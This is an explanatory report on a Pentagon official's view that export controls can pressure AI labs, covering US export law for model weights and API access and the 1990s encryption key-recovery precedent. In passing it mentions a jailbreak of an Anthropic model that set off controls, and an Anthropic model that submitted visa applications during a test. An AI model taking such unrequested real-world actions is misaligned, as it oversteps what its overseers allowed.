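# Emil Michael's claim that export controls can keep AI labs in line

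## What did Emil Michael say, and what does the government want from AI labs?

Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on artificial intelligence. In an interview released on 19 October 2026, he said that export controls are an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons without a government license. Governments mostly use these controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from adversaries, but Michael was talking about also using them to pressure American companies that do not cooperate with their own government. The US government could cite one example, from June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off two new models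 worldwide for 18 days.

The companies in question are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models; PBS counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them. Labs build safeguards against dangerous requests into their models, and a jailbreak is a way to get around those safeguards. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell API access, which lets customers use a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. The difference matters in law because weights can be sent across a border like physical goods, while API access sends only questions and answers across it, and lawyers disagree about whether that is an export.

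### The interview

Michael spoke on video to Amir Efrati and Leo Schwartz on 16 October, the day after the Super Intelligence Force held its first full meeting. The Information published their article, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, the following Monday. Stan (2026) set out Michael's claims the same day for the technology site The Next Web, in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

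The exchange about export controls was brief. A White House official, whom Stan does not name, had already mentioned them as one possible way to pressure companies. The interviewers asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were and gave some reasons. By this account, the phrase "in line" came from the interviewers rather than Michael.

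Michael gave two precedents, the old limits on exporting encryption and the practice of limiting which foreign nationals may use a technology. The government largely gave up the encryption limits around 2000, after years of conflict with software companies. Limits on foreign nationals apply even inside the United States, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. They can therefore cover a lab's own engineers, as they did in June. Froman recounts in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the controls barred foreign nationals everywhere from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Encryption supports Michael's case better. In the 1990s officials offered easier export terms to companies that promised to build in a way to obtain the keys, which comes close to trading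 export permission for cooperation. Limits on foreign nationals are an ordinary way of keeping a technology from foreigners, and by themselves they do not support using a control as leverage.

Michael said the executive branch has many tools besides export controls. Stan reports only one of them by name, enforcement by the Justice Department.

Michael cited an episode from June as proof that the government would act. He said the government found out that someone had jailbroken an Anthropic model, Anthropic refused to pull the model back, and within two hours the company was under export controls. He added that people could count on the president to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue." In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico article based on accounts from officials who spoke anonymously, Cai and Haslett (2026) report that senior officials first spent about a day trying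 to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several tense calls with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The two accounts are consistent if Michael's two hours began at the final refusal, but his version omits the day of persuasion and so makes the government's response seem more automatic than it was.

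Michael also questioned AI companies that call for regulation. He portrayed some firms as warning that their own work may turn dangerous and wanting Washington to halt it, in the hope that no competitor will then overtake them. Trump had made the point more bluntly a month earlier. In September, Amodei warned of catastrophe unless the race to superintelligence slowed down. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) describes the president's attack on him and on other executives who wanted rules. According to *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for* (Shalev, 2026), Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy."

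The suspicion has some basis, since an established company can gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But the conduct Michael described also fits a company that thinks the race is dangerous and cannot drop out without handing the lead to someone else. Only a rule that binds every competitor solves that company's problem. A request for regulation does not by itself show which motive a company has, but the content of the rules might, especially if they would burden the company that proposes them. Amodei kept asking for regulation. At the start of December, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Amodei had a new essay laying out five parts that AI legislation needs.

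Michael told the interviewers, "You can't give models the control over humans." Few people at the labs would disagree with that principle, but it gives them little guidance on what to build or how much a model may do without a person's approval.

His remaining claim was that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon is not up for discussion. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or subvert national security systems. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found the label unlawful and ordered its removal, according to a CNN report reproduced in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). A week after the ruling, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that Michael had not changed his position. By 10 September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified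 AI work had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). If Michael means what he said, good behavior toward the task force will not win back Anthropic's military business, so the company faces the threat of penalties with no prospect of a reward from the Pentagon.

Both headlines overstate what Michael said in these exchanges. He called export controls appropriate, which is a judgment about their legitimacy. The Next Web's "can keep AI labs in line" presents that judgment as a prediction that the controls would work, and The Information's "vows" presents it as a promise to use them on labs that do not cooperate. Michael's closest remark to a promise was conditional on "a real issue," which referred to a dangerous model rather than an uncooperative company.

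There is still a case for the word "vows," since Efrati and Schwartz conducted the interview and heard how Michael spoke. Officials' accounts of June also support it. Michael said a refusal led to the controls, and a senior official gave Fox Business much the same explanation at the time. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the official traced the controls to Anthropic's reaction when the government raised its concerns. On that view, the model's danger and the company's attitude were hard to separate.

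### Michael's offices and powers

Before joining the Pentagon, Michael was a senior executive at Uber. He has worked in Silicon Valley and government for more than two decades and calls himself "one of the best deal guys," according to Fortune (2026). As under secretary for research and engineering, he directs the spread of AI through American military systems, according to 杨's *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

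He also led the negotiations with Anthropic that broke down early in 2026. Anthropic wanted extra safeguards on military uses of its models. Michael argued then, and still argues, that the Pentagon must be able to use any software it buys for all lawful purposes. By the end of February, Fortune had called him the Pentagon's most aggressive public combatant in the dispute, and Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

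Michael does not share the fears that lead some researchers to call for a slowdown. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, warned in a series of posts that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts drew more than 150 million views. At a defense industry conference in Washington, Michael attributed the reaction to fear of data centers and fear of change. 杨 reports that Michael said the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms of AI. Five weeks later he was still counting on cooperation, but with a penalty for labs that refused to cooperate.

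None of his positions lets him impose that penalty himself. The Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civil and military uses, and it sent Anthropic the June letter. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, said that the letter was private and some of its details had not come out, but that it in some way regulated access to the model from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States. The decision to act went higher than Commerce. On the morning of the day the letter went out, Bessent, Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to discuss the model, according to Cai and Haslett.

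On the task force, Michael handles the government's relationship with the labs and how they report incidents. This gives him a different kind of influence, because if officials debate whether a lab has cooperated, the account they see of its conduct will probably be his.

Michael and the Commerce Department have not always agreed about who deserves pressure. Around the start of September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had made up with the government after a small quarrel. Michael answered that he was glad the company had settled matters with the rest of the government, but that the Pentagon had its own needs. Curi concluded that the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic. Lutnick's department controls the export restrictions that Michael spoke of in October, and six weeks earlier Lutnick had taken a friendlier view of Anthropic, the only lab that had been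 subjected to them. Michael's threat can be carried out only if Commerce agrees or the president tells it to act.

### What "in line" means

Michael did not list the labs' duties. What the government wants from them is spread across an executive order, a pledge, the task force's work and a reporting system he had yet to build. None of these was legally binding on labs when he gave the interview.

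The most detailed of them is the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. By then, labs had built models that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at scale, and *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) presents the order as the administration's response to reports of that ability. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) divides the order into three areas: cybersecurity for federal systems and critical infrastructure, a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release a model, and an instruction to the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing law. The last of these only loosely matches Michael's remark about the Justice Department, which concerned the companies that build the models.

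Under the framework for developers, a lab with a "covered frontier model" may give the government access to it up to 30 days before a wider release, and agencies use the time to look for security risks. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and several other agencies 60 days to design the process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). "Trusted partners" outside the government may also get early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The aim of early access is to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to exploit them.

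Trump had wanted a lighter order than the one his staff first drafted. The draft gave the government 90 days with each model, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump called off the signing ceremony for it on 21 May. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead," according to PBS. He signed the 30-day version without a ceremony.

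The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Federal agencies have to follow it, but labs may decline to take part. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two models. This didn't formally contradict the order, because Commerce relied on export law. But a lab deciding whether to volunteer its next model would still have learned what can happen when officials are unhappy with a release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, had already interpreted the order as a signal that models with advanced cyber capabilities may require closer coordination with the government. Before the end of June, OpenAI had made a larger concession than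 showing officials a model early. It had agreed to let the administration screen the users of a new model, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

The pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the chief executives of AI companies signed in September. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the executive branch to adopt "Super Intelligence" as its official term for AI. Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) reports that six frontier developers are working with the White House under the accord. Trump has called it "morally binding," in effect conceding that it is not legally binding. A company that ignores the accord would break its word, but the accord itself carries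 no penalty.

That could change, because Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, Daws writes. American finance has long had such bodies, including FINRA, which oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. FINRA can enforce its rules because a firm generally has to be a member to deal with the public. An equivalent for AI would need similar leverage over the labs, which could come from licenses to serve foreign customers, since every large lab wants one.

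Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, the week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Clayton chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Michael lead it with him. The vice president, the defense secretary, Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks are members. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, its main task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's responsibility should be.

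At their meeting on 15 October, the members adopted a charter that organizes the work of officials and places no duty on companies. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from the charter's adoption, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civil and military uses; and "model control and accountability." The last topic is the closest on the agenda to Michael's remark about control over humans. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

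The task force has spoken most sharply about incidents. In the week of the meeting, its four leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility." Stan reports this warning as a message from officials, not backed by any regulation. The first case the leaders took up was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Michael's job is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar trouble.

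Reporting a jailbreak early carries a risk for a lab. A jailbreak set off the June controls, and the official who will collect the reports considers export controls an appropriate way to pressure labs. A prompt report shows that the lab is cooperating, but it also gives the government the facts on which to restrict its model. A lab that keeps quiet runs the risk that someone else will tell the White House first, as happened in June, when the tip about Anthropic's safeguards came from Amazon, one of its investors. Michael's system will work best if labs believe that a prompt report earns them lenient treatment. In the interview he spoke about the penalty for refusing to act, but Stan records no assurance for labs that come forward.

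## How do US export controls work, and what in an AI model could they cover?

The controls Michael spoke of are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act authorizes the president to regulate exports of technology and other items, and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that exporters have to follow.

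The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and BIS handles "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses as well as uses in war, terrorism or law enforcement (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). An AI model that can both repair software and find ways to break into it fits that description.

### How an exporter finds out whether it needs a license

An exporter first determines whether its item is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. *Part 734*, which defines the regulations' scope, gives BIS jurisdiction over nearly everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world, as well as some foreign goods made with American parts or technology.

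The most important exception for AI is for published material. Most software and technology fall outside the EAR once someone makes them available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting them on an open website. On an ordinary reading, this exempts model weights that anyone can download. The weights that Anthropic and OpenAI keep private are still subject to the EAR.

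An item can fall under US jurisdiction without needing an export license. The exporter next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. In the code 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment or software. The classification, the destination, the user and the intended use then determine whether the exporter needs a license.

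BIS's 19 November 2026 rule on advanced AI chips shows how these factors work together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send such a chip to Singapore, but a buyer headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. Whatever the destination, an exporter also needs a license if it knows that the chip will go into a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across the data center or a linked group of data centers.

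An item that is subject to the EAR but is not on the list is labeled EAR99. Most EAR99 exports need no license. But Cremean points out that controls on particular users and uses still apply to unlisted items, so a lab cannot assume that its product is free of controls just because it is unlisted.

An exporter that needs a license must apply to BIS and wait for approval before going ahead. License exceptions let exporters proceed with some transactions without applying, if they meet published conditions. A license requirement is not formally a ban, but it may have much the same effect on a company that has to stop serving its foreign customers while it waits.

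Under the U.S. Code, a person who willfully violates export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a civil fine without showing that the violation was willful. Its *Penalties* page gives the maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is greater for transactions above about $187,000, which include many business contracts for AI.

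The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and is still current. Agencies normally raise such fines with inflation every year, but a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price data for October 2025. The White House budget director told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, which bars other businesses from taking part in exports with it. To stop a violation that is under way or about to happen, BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. It usually covers all of a company's exports, so it could do more damage than a fine to a lab with customers around the world.

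### Exports inside the United States

The limits on foreign nationals that Michael cited come from the deemed-export rule, which applies when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, green card holder or protected refugee. The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada.

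According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company "releases" technology or source code under these rules when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Explaining a machine's design to a foreign visitor over lunch may therefore count as a release, but letting him walk past the machine does not if he learns nothing about how it works.

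The deemed-export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. A foreign engineer in California can generally run a controlled program without causing a deemed export, though reading its source code might require a license. Shipping either form abroad is an export.

Model weights do not fit neatly into either category. Programmers don't write them, and they do nothing until a separate program uses them to calculate answers. In 2025 BIS classified them as technology, which would make showing them to a foreign engineer a deemed export. Showing them would not be a deemed export if they are closer to object code.

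### Published rules and private letters

BIS usually changes the rules by publishing the new text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A published rule applies to every exporter, and anyone can read it and challenge its reasoning. BIS can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company that it now needs a license for a specified transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the government does not publish the letter.

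With a letter, BIS can choose a single company and need not explain itself in public. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letters spare BIS the delay of asking for public comments before it acts. That advantage is smaller, because BIS can also move quickly with published rules. Its November 2026 rule on chips took effect on the day of publication, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

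The legal basis for the letters is narrower than their use against an AI lab might suggest. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces them to ECRA, which lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a license for activity that Commerce finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The EAR have a similar clause for certain goods made abroad. Two senior officials can give or direct the notice under that clause, orally if a written version follows within two working days.

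Agencies normally have to send new rules to Congress, which can vote them down. A letter to one company is probably exempt from this check too, because according to GAO the requirement does not cover rules that address one identified entity and its particular circumstances.

BIS has used the letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and according to Just Security, they often come before broader public restrictions. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, received one in August 2022 about its best data-center chips, and BIS published general limits on such chips that October. Nvidia received further letters in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. BIS used one of them to stop sales of the H20, even though the chip complied with the published limits, as Nvidia had designed it to do.

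The chip letters still allowed Nvidia to sell to most of the world, but the June order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals everywhere, a scope that Just Security calls unprecedented.

### The entry for model weights

BIS has put the weights of general-purpose AI models on the control list once. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The weights got their own entry, 4E091. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

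The rule also covered foreign labs. If a company trained a model of this size in a foreign data center that used controlled chips, the weights were subject to the EAR wherever the company sent them. Fine-tuning such a model (training it further for a particular purpose) did not exempt it from the rule.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive." Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told officials not to enforce it.

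That announcement did not repeal the rule. Commerce acknowledged to GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until officials finished a new rulemaking, and on 12 May 2026 GAO concluded that it was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against it, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. People often date the rule's end to the announcement or earlier. Rozenshtein, for instance, writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office.

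The June letter to Anthropic came exactly a month after GAO's decision. An entry for model weights was still on the list then, though BIS had been telling companies for more than a year that it would not enforce it. The letter is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials relied on the entry. The entry would have been an awkward basis for cutting off customers, because it covered weights and Anthropic's customers never received any.

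The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same November rule that tightened the limits on chips, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and notes that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster confirms that 4E091, the entry for model weights, is gone. Closed weights are still under BIS's jurisdiction because they are of US origin and unpublished. BIS could therefore control them again with a new entry, and it could try to impose the same control on a single lab by letter.

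### One lab and four possible targets

Suppose a lab in San Francisco keeps its best model on its own servers. It employs a Canadian engineer on a work visa, sells API access to a customer in Toronto, and wants to put a copy of the weights in a data center in London. The government could control the weights, the source code, the model's outputs or API access, and its choice would determine which of these people and places the control affects.

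Sending the weights to London is an export, even if the lab owns the data center there, because the EAR count any transmission of an item out of the United States as one. The lab would probably not need a license today, since the list has no entry for weights and Britain is a close ally, but BIS could start requiring one. The customer in Toronto never receives the weights, so a control on them would not affect that contract.

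The engineer's position is less certain. If the weights count as technology and she inspects them, the lab has made a deemed export to Canada. But the definition of release suits blueprints better than weights, because an engineer can learn how a machine works from its blueprint but would learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. The danger with weights is that someone will copy and run them. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights alone would apply to foreign employees like her, who may include the researchers a lab needs to fix the problem that worries the government.

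The engineer's case is clearer for source code. If the lab has not published the programs it wrote to train and run its model, letting her read them is a deemed export to Canada. Sending them to London with the weights is an ordinary export. The customer in Toronto sees none of this code, so a control on it would slow the lab's engineering without directly affecting its sales.

Outputs do reach Toronto, but most of them contain nothing that the EAR regulate. A contract summary, for example, is not "technology" in the legal sense. That term covers information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein argues that it could include some of what a model writes, such as help with tools for cyberattacks. Such an answer might be an export when it goes to the customer, and a deemed export when the engineer reads it in San Francisco. The lab cannot identify these cases from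 its customer list, because an answer's legal status depends on its content. It has to rely on its safeguards to block the controlled material, and in June the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough.

API access is the disputed case, because the customer in Toronto uses the model while its weights and source code stay in San Francisco. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. That is why the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. Even BIS's November rule, which has "remote access" in its title, requires a license for shipping chips to data centers. The engineer's use of the model is also hard to classify as an export, since she can query it without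 seeing its weights or code.

A control on access would still affect the lab more than any of the others. It would cut off the customer in Toronto, the engineer, and any foreign user of the copy in London. Anthropic understood the June letter as this kind of control. Access is also what a lab sells, so it is the most useful target for officials who want leverage over the company.

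## What happened when the US controlled exports of encryption?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. Michael cited the old limits on exporting it as a precedent for controls on AI companies. The limits were first meant to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and armies. In the 1990s the Clinton administration also used them to push American companies to build products that the government could unlock. Dozens of companies accepted the deal it offered, which lasted only two years.

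### Weak keys for foreign customers

After the Second World War, governments and armies bought nearly all encryption equipment, and the State Department regulated it as a munition, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that the munitions rules worked badly for software companies. A company needed individual licenses that named the customer, but many companies sold through dealers and did not know who their customers were. Approval could take months, and officials could refuse a license even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere.

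Anyone in the United States could use encryption of any strength. When university researchers began publishing work on codes in the 1970s, the NSA hoped for legal restraints, but a committee proposed only that authors submit their papers voluntarily. The government could still restrict exports. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.

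In a well-designed system, an attacker has to try keys until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. According to Diffie and Landau, a 1992 personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in about a month. That was slow enough to hinder an agency sifting through millions of messages, but it gave little protection to a company if an attacker was willing to run a computer for a month to get its secrets.

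The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, showed that these were weak too, using a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tried more than 88 billion keys a second. EFF reported that the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching roughly a quarter of the possibilities. At that speed it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

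Americans could legally buy stronger encryption than companies could export, but companies often did not make it. Diffie and Landau give several reasons. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second version for the home market would have been expensive to build, would have had to work with the foreign one, and would have shown foreign customers that they were getting a weaker product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere, so the export limits also made products less secure in the United States.

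### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Encryption that no company sold was harder to control. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote an email security program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its keys were far longer than the export rules permitted, and it spread over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated him for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation.

Diffie and Landau suspect that MIT Press's publication of PGP's source code as a book had something to do with it. The book used a typeface that a computer could scan easily, so anyone abroad could buy a copy and turn it back into a working program. The government did not challenge the implied claim that the First Amendment protected the book. In 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, arranged for a Swiss firm to build a product from the specifications in a book, and a Dutch firm sold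 the result under the PGP name.

### The key-recovery bargain

In 1993 the administration proposed the Clipper chip, its first plan for keeping its access to messages. The chip had 80-bit encryption and a built-in way for the government to get the keys, which federal agencies would hold. The plan did not depend on export permission. Industry objected strongly, and few customers wanted the chip.

On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced a new policy on encryption exports, and Commerce put it into effect on 30 December. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to Commerce's. Companies could now export 56-bit products under a license exception, "in exchange for specific commitments to key recovery products and services."

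In a key-recovery system, someone besides the user holds the information needed to decrypt the messages. The holder could be an outside company or a separate unit within the customer's own organization. Under the 1996 rule, Commerce had to approve the holder, whose staff had to either pass a credit check and have no criminal convictions, or hold a security clearance. When officials with legal authority asked for a key, the holder had to produce it within two hours, without the user's knowledge. The product could not encrypt anything until the key was recoverable. Products that met these terms could be exported with keys of any length.

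To sell ordinary 56-bit products abroad, a company had to send the Commerce Department a letter from its senior management with a plan for developing or marketing products with key recovery. The plan set milestones, and the company had to report its progress every six months to renew its permission. The arrangement ran until the end of 1998. After that, companies could keep supporting the 56-bit products they had already sold, but they would not be able to sell those products to new customers.

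No law required companies to do any of this, and the government was open about using export permission to get it. The Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Technology* describes export controls as the administration's "indirect route" to influencing products at home. Officials chose this route partly because they doubted they could change the policy on domestic use. In September 1997, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told senators that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into their products. Gore said this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed.

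Companies responded quickly, and 37 of them submitted plans in the first eight months. Commerce approved 32 and rejected none. The permission was valuable. In February 1997 Digital Equipment Corporation announced in *Digital Wins US Dept of Comm. Approval to Export Encryption Prod* (1997) that it could export its AltaVista Tunnel, which linked offices securely over the internet. The company said the "Virtual Private Networks" it sold to Americans could now become "Global Private Networks." In May Cisco (1997) began selling worldwide 56-bit security software that it previously could not sell to most foreign customers.

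The companies delivered much less in the same eight months. Eight submitted key-recovery products for review, and Commerce approved three for export under the new exception. Trusted Information Systems won permission to export its RecoverKey system with keys of up to 128 bits, according to American Banker's *US allowing export of more secure data encryption systems*, and Cylink was exporting strong encryption using a system called CyKey. A group of companies also formed the Key Recovery Alliance to study the obstacles to key-recovery products that customers would buy. By March 1998, some of its members had joined a new coalition of more than 100 companies and organizations that lobbied against mandatory key recovery and export controls on strong encryption.

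The design of the bargain helps explain the gap, because a company could start exporting as soon as Commerce approved its plan, while the key-recovery products were due later. Officials could check progress at the six-monthly renewals, but they were judging "good faith efforts" to promote a kind of product that few customers had asked for. Businesses wanted spare keys for stored files in case an employee lost one, but they had much less use for spare keys to their phone calls and messages, which police and intelligence agencies also wanted to access.

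### Why the policy collapsed

In early 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley said that the policy was right but its implementation was a failure. That September the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. On 31 December the Bureau of Export Administration issued the rule that carried this out. The rule abolished the plans and the progress reviews, so companies that had made promises no longer had to report on them.

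A year later the administration also dropped its limits on key length. Rules that took effect on 14 January 2000 let companies export retail encryption products of any strength, after a technical review, to non-government customers in all but seven countries. Some controls remained, including reporting requirements and licenses for sales to foreign governments.

By then, permission to export 56-bit encryption was losing its value. EFF had publicly broken 56-bit DES, and customers around the world had come to expect 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use. They could also buy from foreign suppliers. A 1997 survey counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 from the US. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration argued in *Encryption*, part of its 1999 report on export controls, that American products were generally better and that American companies still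 dominated the market. But it conceded that few if any customers checked the quality of the encryption before buying, and that some foreign producers advertised their freedom from US controls.

The policy also needed other governments to adopt key recovery, and most did not. 1997 guidelines from the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development allowed governments to seek access to keys but did not endorse the idea, and the European Commission expressed strong reservations. Cryptographers warned that key recovery would give attackers a new way in. Diffie and Landau write that the government was also a dissatisfied customer, because the military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software and the export limits discouraged companies from making it secure.

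The final pressure came from Congress. By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had 257 cosponsors in the House, a majority, and had passed five committees, though two of them had rewritten it to give the president more power. Diffie and Landau think the administration changed its rules when it did to keep Congress from taking away its power by law. They also note that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

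The older limits had worked better, at least for the agencies that wanted them. Diffie and Landau judge that export controls kept strong encryption out of wide use for about forty years. The attempt to make companies build something new failed quickly because officials could stop a sale by refusing a license but could not make customers want the product officials preferred.

### Code as speech

While companies bargained, three people went to court over their right to distribute encryption code. Philip Karn wanted to export a diskette of source code already printed in a book. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but classified the diskette as a defense article. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's case, ruling that the law did not let courts review that classification. He also rejected Karn's free-speech claim, reasoning that the government was regulating what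 the code could do, not the ideas in it. Karn appealed, but authority over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department by the time the appeals court heard the case in January 1997, and the court sent the case back to the lower court.

Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it, even in an academic paper. The department later dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code. In 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government restriction that blocks speech before it happens. She ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's new regulations in 1997.

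The Ninth Circuit court of appeals agreed with her by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority found that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas. It objected that officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, a standard it thought barely limited their discretion. The regulations also set no firm deadline for a final decision and barred courts from reviewing it. The majority quoted a Supreme Court warning that such power makes people censor themselves even if officials never abuse it.

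That ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government issued new rules in January 2000. Bernstein's victory therefore set no precedent, though people still cite its reasoning.

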